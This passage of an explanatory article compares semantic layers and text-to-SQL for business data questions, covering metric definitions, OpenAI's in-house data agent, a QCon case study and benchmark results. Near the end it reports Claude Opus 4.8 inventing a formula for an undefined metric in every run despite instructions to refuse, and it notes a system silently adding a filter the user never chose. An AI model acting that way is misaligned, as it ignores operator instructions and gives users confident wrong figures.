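also_called: [efficiency, efficient, cost-to-income]
formula: sum(cost) / sum(revenue)
level: branch
filter: branch_status = 'open'
default_period: last full quarter
better: lower
owner: finance department
```

When the manager asks, "Which branch is more efficient?", the request goes through four steps.

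1. The model finds "efficient" among the listed names and selects `efficiency_ratio`.
2. It writes a short structured request for that metric by branch. The manager gave no period, so the request has none.
3. Ordinary software looks up the entry and adds the formula, the filter and the default period.
4. The software generates the query and runs it.

```sql
SELECT branch, SUM(cost) / SUM(revenue) AS efficiency_ratio
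FROM branch_accounts
WHERE branch_status = 'open' AND quarter = '2026-Q3'
GROUP BY branch
ORDER BY efficiency_ratio
```

The result is 55% for branch B and 60% for branch A. The model's only decision was the match in the first step. After that, the same request always produces the same query.

Filters and the level of detail can matter as much as the formula. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives examples from car dealerships, where "service revenue" covers only closed retail orders, posted charges and active dealers. A repair order can have several lines, so the definition has to specify that each order counts once. Otherwise, a program that counts lines overstates the number of orders.

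The default period is still a choice made for the user. Branch A does better over twelve months, but the manager will see the quarterly result only because someone in finance wrote "last full quarter" in a file. Pillai's system also had to choose a period when three test questions omitted the year. It used the year to date, while the reference answers assumed 2025. Pillai called the system's choice reasonable and added the year to the questions.

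Some organizations skip the software and put the definitions in a document that the model reads with each question. This is cheaper, but the model still writes the SQL and can misapply or ignore a definition.

### Two company systems

OpenAI relies mostly on context that the model reads. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a system for a company with 70,000 data sets and more than 3,500 people who use them. The agent draws on six sources:

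- table structures, links between tables and past queries
- descriptions of tables and columns by experts
- the code that produces each table, which OpenAI's coding agent reads and summarizes
- internal messages and documents, including official definitions of important metrics
- saved corrections
- live queries to the database when the other information is missing or out of date

If a request is unclear, the agent asks for clarification. If nobody replies, it uses a default. For a question about business growth that gives no dates, the default may be the last seven days or the last 30, and the two periods can show opposite trends. For example, if a product had 700 sign-ups in the last seven days and 750 in the seven days before, but 3,300 in the last 30 days and 3,000 in the 30 days before that, sign-ups fell by 7% over the shorter period and rose by 10% over the longer one. The agent summarizes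 its assumptions beside each answer, so an attentive user can find out which period it used.

In the conference talk *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, Xu (2026) gave an example of a correction to OpenAI's agent. The agent had counted daily active users from user IDs alone. Someone explained that, for this purpose, an active user had to have sent at least one message, external users didn't count, and days followed Pacific time. The agent saved the correction and applied it to later queries. A saved correction can apply to one person, one Slack channel or the whole company. The scope matters because a correction that suits one team could change another team's numbers without anyone noticing. Xu said that some saved corrections are bad or conflict with each other, and that OpenAI removes these in a separate process.

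OpenAI sells the models and tools behind this agent, and its article gives no accuracy figures. InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a talk at the QCon software conference, does report accuracy. It describes a company that began with plain text-to-SQL in 2024. The company's first system searched about a million tables for likely matches and had a model write the query in one step. Fewer than 40% of the queries gave the right result, even on a simplified test of about 50 questions, partly because the model had table descriptions but no business rules.

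The company later added a semantic model. For "yesterday's GMV in Singapore" (gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold), the language model now names only the metric, date and region, and a separate engine turns these into SQL. The speaker said accuracy improved, but the company had also changed how the system found tables and checked queries, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from definitions. Simple exploratory questions still go to text-to-SQL.

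The system also uses the user's profile to fill gaps in a question. If someone in Singapore operations asks about GMV, it can automatically add a filter for Singapore. This will usually be right, but sometimes that person will need the company-wide figure, and the system may apply a filter they didn't choose.

### Tests with and without definitions

Four studies from 2026 tested the same models on the same questions with and without added definitions. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the semantic-layer vendor Cube, used a retail database and a short document explaining its terms and quirks. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues used anonymized questions from business users, mostly about finance and treasury. Pillai, who works for the car-services company Cox Automotive, tested definitions on US vehicle-safety records and invented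 dealership data. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* tested eight model setups with and without explanatory comments on database columns.

| Test | Questions | Model or agent | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
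| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 99 | GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | 1,066 | Claude Code | 6.8% | 15.9% with long documents, 21.4% with only the relevant rules |
| Pillai, vehicle safety | 40 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 68% |
| *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* | 21 | Best of eight setups | 43% | 57% |

Definitions helped in every row, but by very different amounts. The retail test shows most clearly why they help. In that database, "sales" means online sales unless otherwise specified, and "last quarter" means the end of 2009, when the data stop. A model can't work out the first convention from column names. However, the reference answers follow the same conventions as the document, so a model that counted sales in all channels scored zero even though its reading was reasonable. Part of the gain therefore came from telling the models which reading would be marked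 correct. Telling a model which reading to use is also the purpose of a company's definitions, provided its users want that reading.

Background information also improved accuracy in older tests with no semantic-layer vendor involved. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results from BIRD, where adding a sentence of background knowledge to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' from 72.4% to 93.0%. People gained about as much as the model, which suggests that the databases lacked information both needed.

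The much lower scores in the study by Liao and colleagues have another cause. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts got 84.0% right when they had the relevant rules, while Claude Code got 20.3%. The rules were evidently good enough for people, but the agent couldn't turn them into the long queries the questions required. Software that generates the query from a definition would do part of that work. The advantage of short, relevant rules over long documents fits OpenAI's experience too. Tang told VentureBeat that its agent did better with less context, as long as the context was accurate and well chosen.

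The explanation for Pillai's small gain must be different. With definitions, the model stopped omitting required filters, which it had done on 73% of the questions, yet accuracy rose by only three points. Many of the missing filters can't have changed the result. About a third of the queries also broke a rule the model hadn't been given, which limited each manufacturer's analysts to complaints about their own company. Pillai's full system got all the answers right in this test, but it had that rule and also checked every query before running it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

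Definitions also help only if the model finds the right one. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, gave recent models labels, definitions and units for more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands. In English, GPT-6 scored 0.74 out of 1 for returning the right numbers when it received the correct tables, and 0.52 when a search tool had to find them. At most 16% of any model's answers matched the reference fully, but in a further 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the run, the query returned exactly the right values and failed only on layout. Every model received the definitions, so the study can't show what effect the definitions had.

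The same is true of an evaluation by Mathematica, a research and consulting firm that offers to help clients evaluate AI. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) used 35 tasks based on US census survey data and reports that ambiguous labels and weak documentation made results worse. But the experiment compared models that could run code on the data with models that could only reason about the task. It didn't vary the documentation, so the remark about labels is an observation rather than a measured effect.

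### When the official definition is wrong

A semantic layer can't settle a disagreement that the organization hasn't settled. Departments within one company can count the same thing differently, just as two regulators define the efficiency ratio differently. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of broadband companies whose billing and network teams have different subscriber counts. One team could count a household that has signed a contract but has no connection yet, while the other leaves it out. The Open Semantic Interchange, a shared file format for definitions, became public in January 2026. It should make definitions easier to move between programs, but someone still has to decide whether to use one count or keep two with different names.

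Definitions also go out of date. Lageweg and colleagues note that the method for calculating electricity prices in the Dutch consumer price index changed in 2023, so a comparison across that year needs to account for both methods. Their tables also differ on whether "green energy" includes biomass. OpenAI found that people didn't keep table descriptions current, so its coding agent now rereads the underlying code every day. Rereading the code can reveal that a calculation has changed, but not that managers have started to mean something else by the number.

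New questions may use terms that haven't been defined. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for the semantic-layer vendor dbt Labs, write in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* that the two approaches "fail in very different ways." As Rumiantsau and Fokeev summarize their results, a semantic layer usually refuses when it can't answer, while text-to-SQL tends to return a confident wrong number. A refusal is safer, but the system must first recognize that the term is missing. When Pillai asked about a "year-over-year change" that the definitions didn't cover, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs, despite instructions to refuse undefined metrics.

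Some practitioners think the restriction is too limiting. In *Agents Are Eating the Semantic Layer*, an AI Council conference talk, an early advocate of semantic layers argues that they now limit what agents can answer, because someone has to anticipate every question. The objection is fair for exploratory work, which the company in the QCon talk exempted from the restriction. It is less convincing for a figure that many people use every month, since the bank can anticipate that managers will ask about efficiency.

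The most troublesome failure is a wrong match. Suppose the manager wants loans per staff hour and the system matches "efficient" to the cost ratio. The answer then comes with an approved name and a formula from the finance department, so the manager has less reason to doubt it. In the earlier example with ten hours of wasted work, a silent choice cost 93 minutes on average. Say the semantic layer raises the chance of a right reading from 70% to 90%, but its authority lowers the share of wrong readings that users notice from 50% to 20%. The expected cost is then

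0.1 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 600) = 48.4 minutes

That is still a large improvement. But if the layer raised the share of correct readings only to 80%, the time lost would be 96.8 minutes, slightly more than before. These percentages are invented, and none of the tests above measured whether people check official figures less carefully. A system can reduce the risk by showing the definition it matched and offering the nearest alternatives.

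### Writing a complete request

Someone without a semantic layer can put the definition in the question. Four details settle most of it: the formula, the period, the population and the unit. The bank manager could write:

"For each branch open throughout July 1 to September 30, 2026, divide total costs by total revenue for that period. Give the result as a percentage, and list any records you left out."

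The last clause covers problems the manager can't see in advance, such as missing cost entries. A manager who doesn't know which formula to use can ask the model for the possible measures and choose one before it calculates anything.

For questions that come up often, keeping the definitions in a file and attaching it to each conversation is easier. The document in the retail test was a plain-text file of this kind, like one a data team might write for a new analyst. It contained formulas and explained quirks in the data, such as a promotion code of 1 meaning "no discount". Dating each definition helps later readers judge whether it still applies.

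If a company has a semantic layer, users should call a metric by its official name when they want the official version and describe the calculation when they want something else. If a manager asks for "loans per staff hour, not the efficiency ratio", the system is much less likely to choose the wrong metric.
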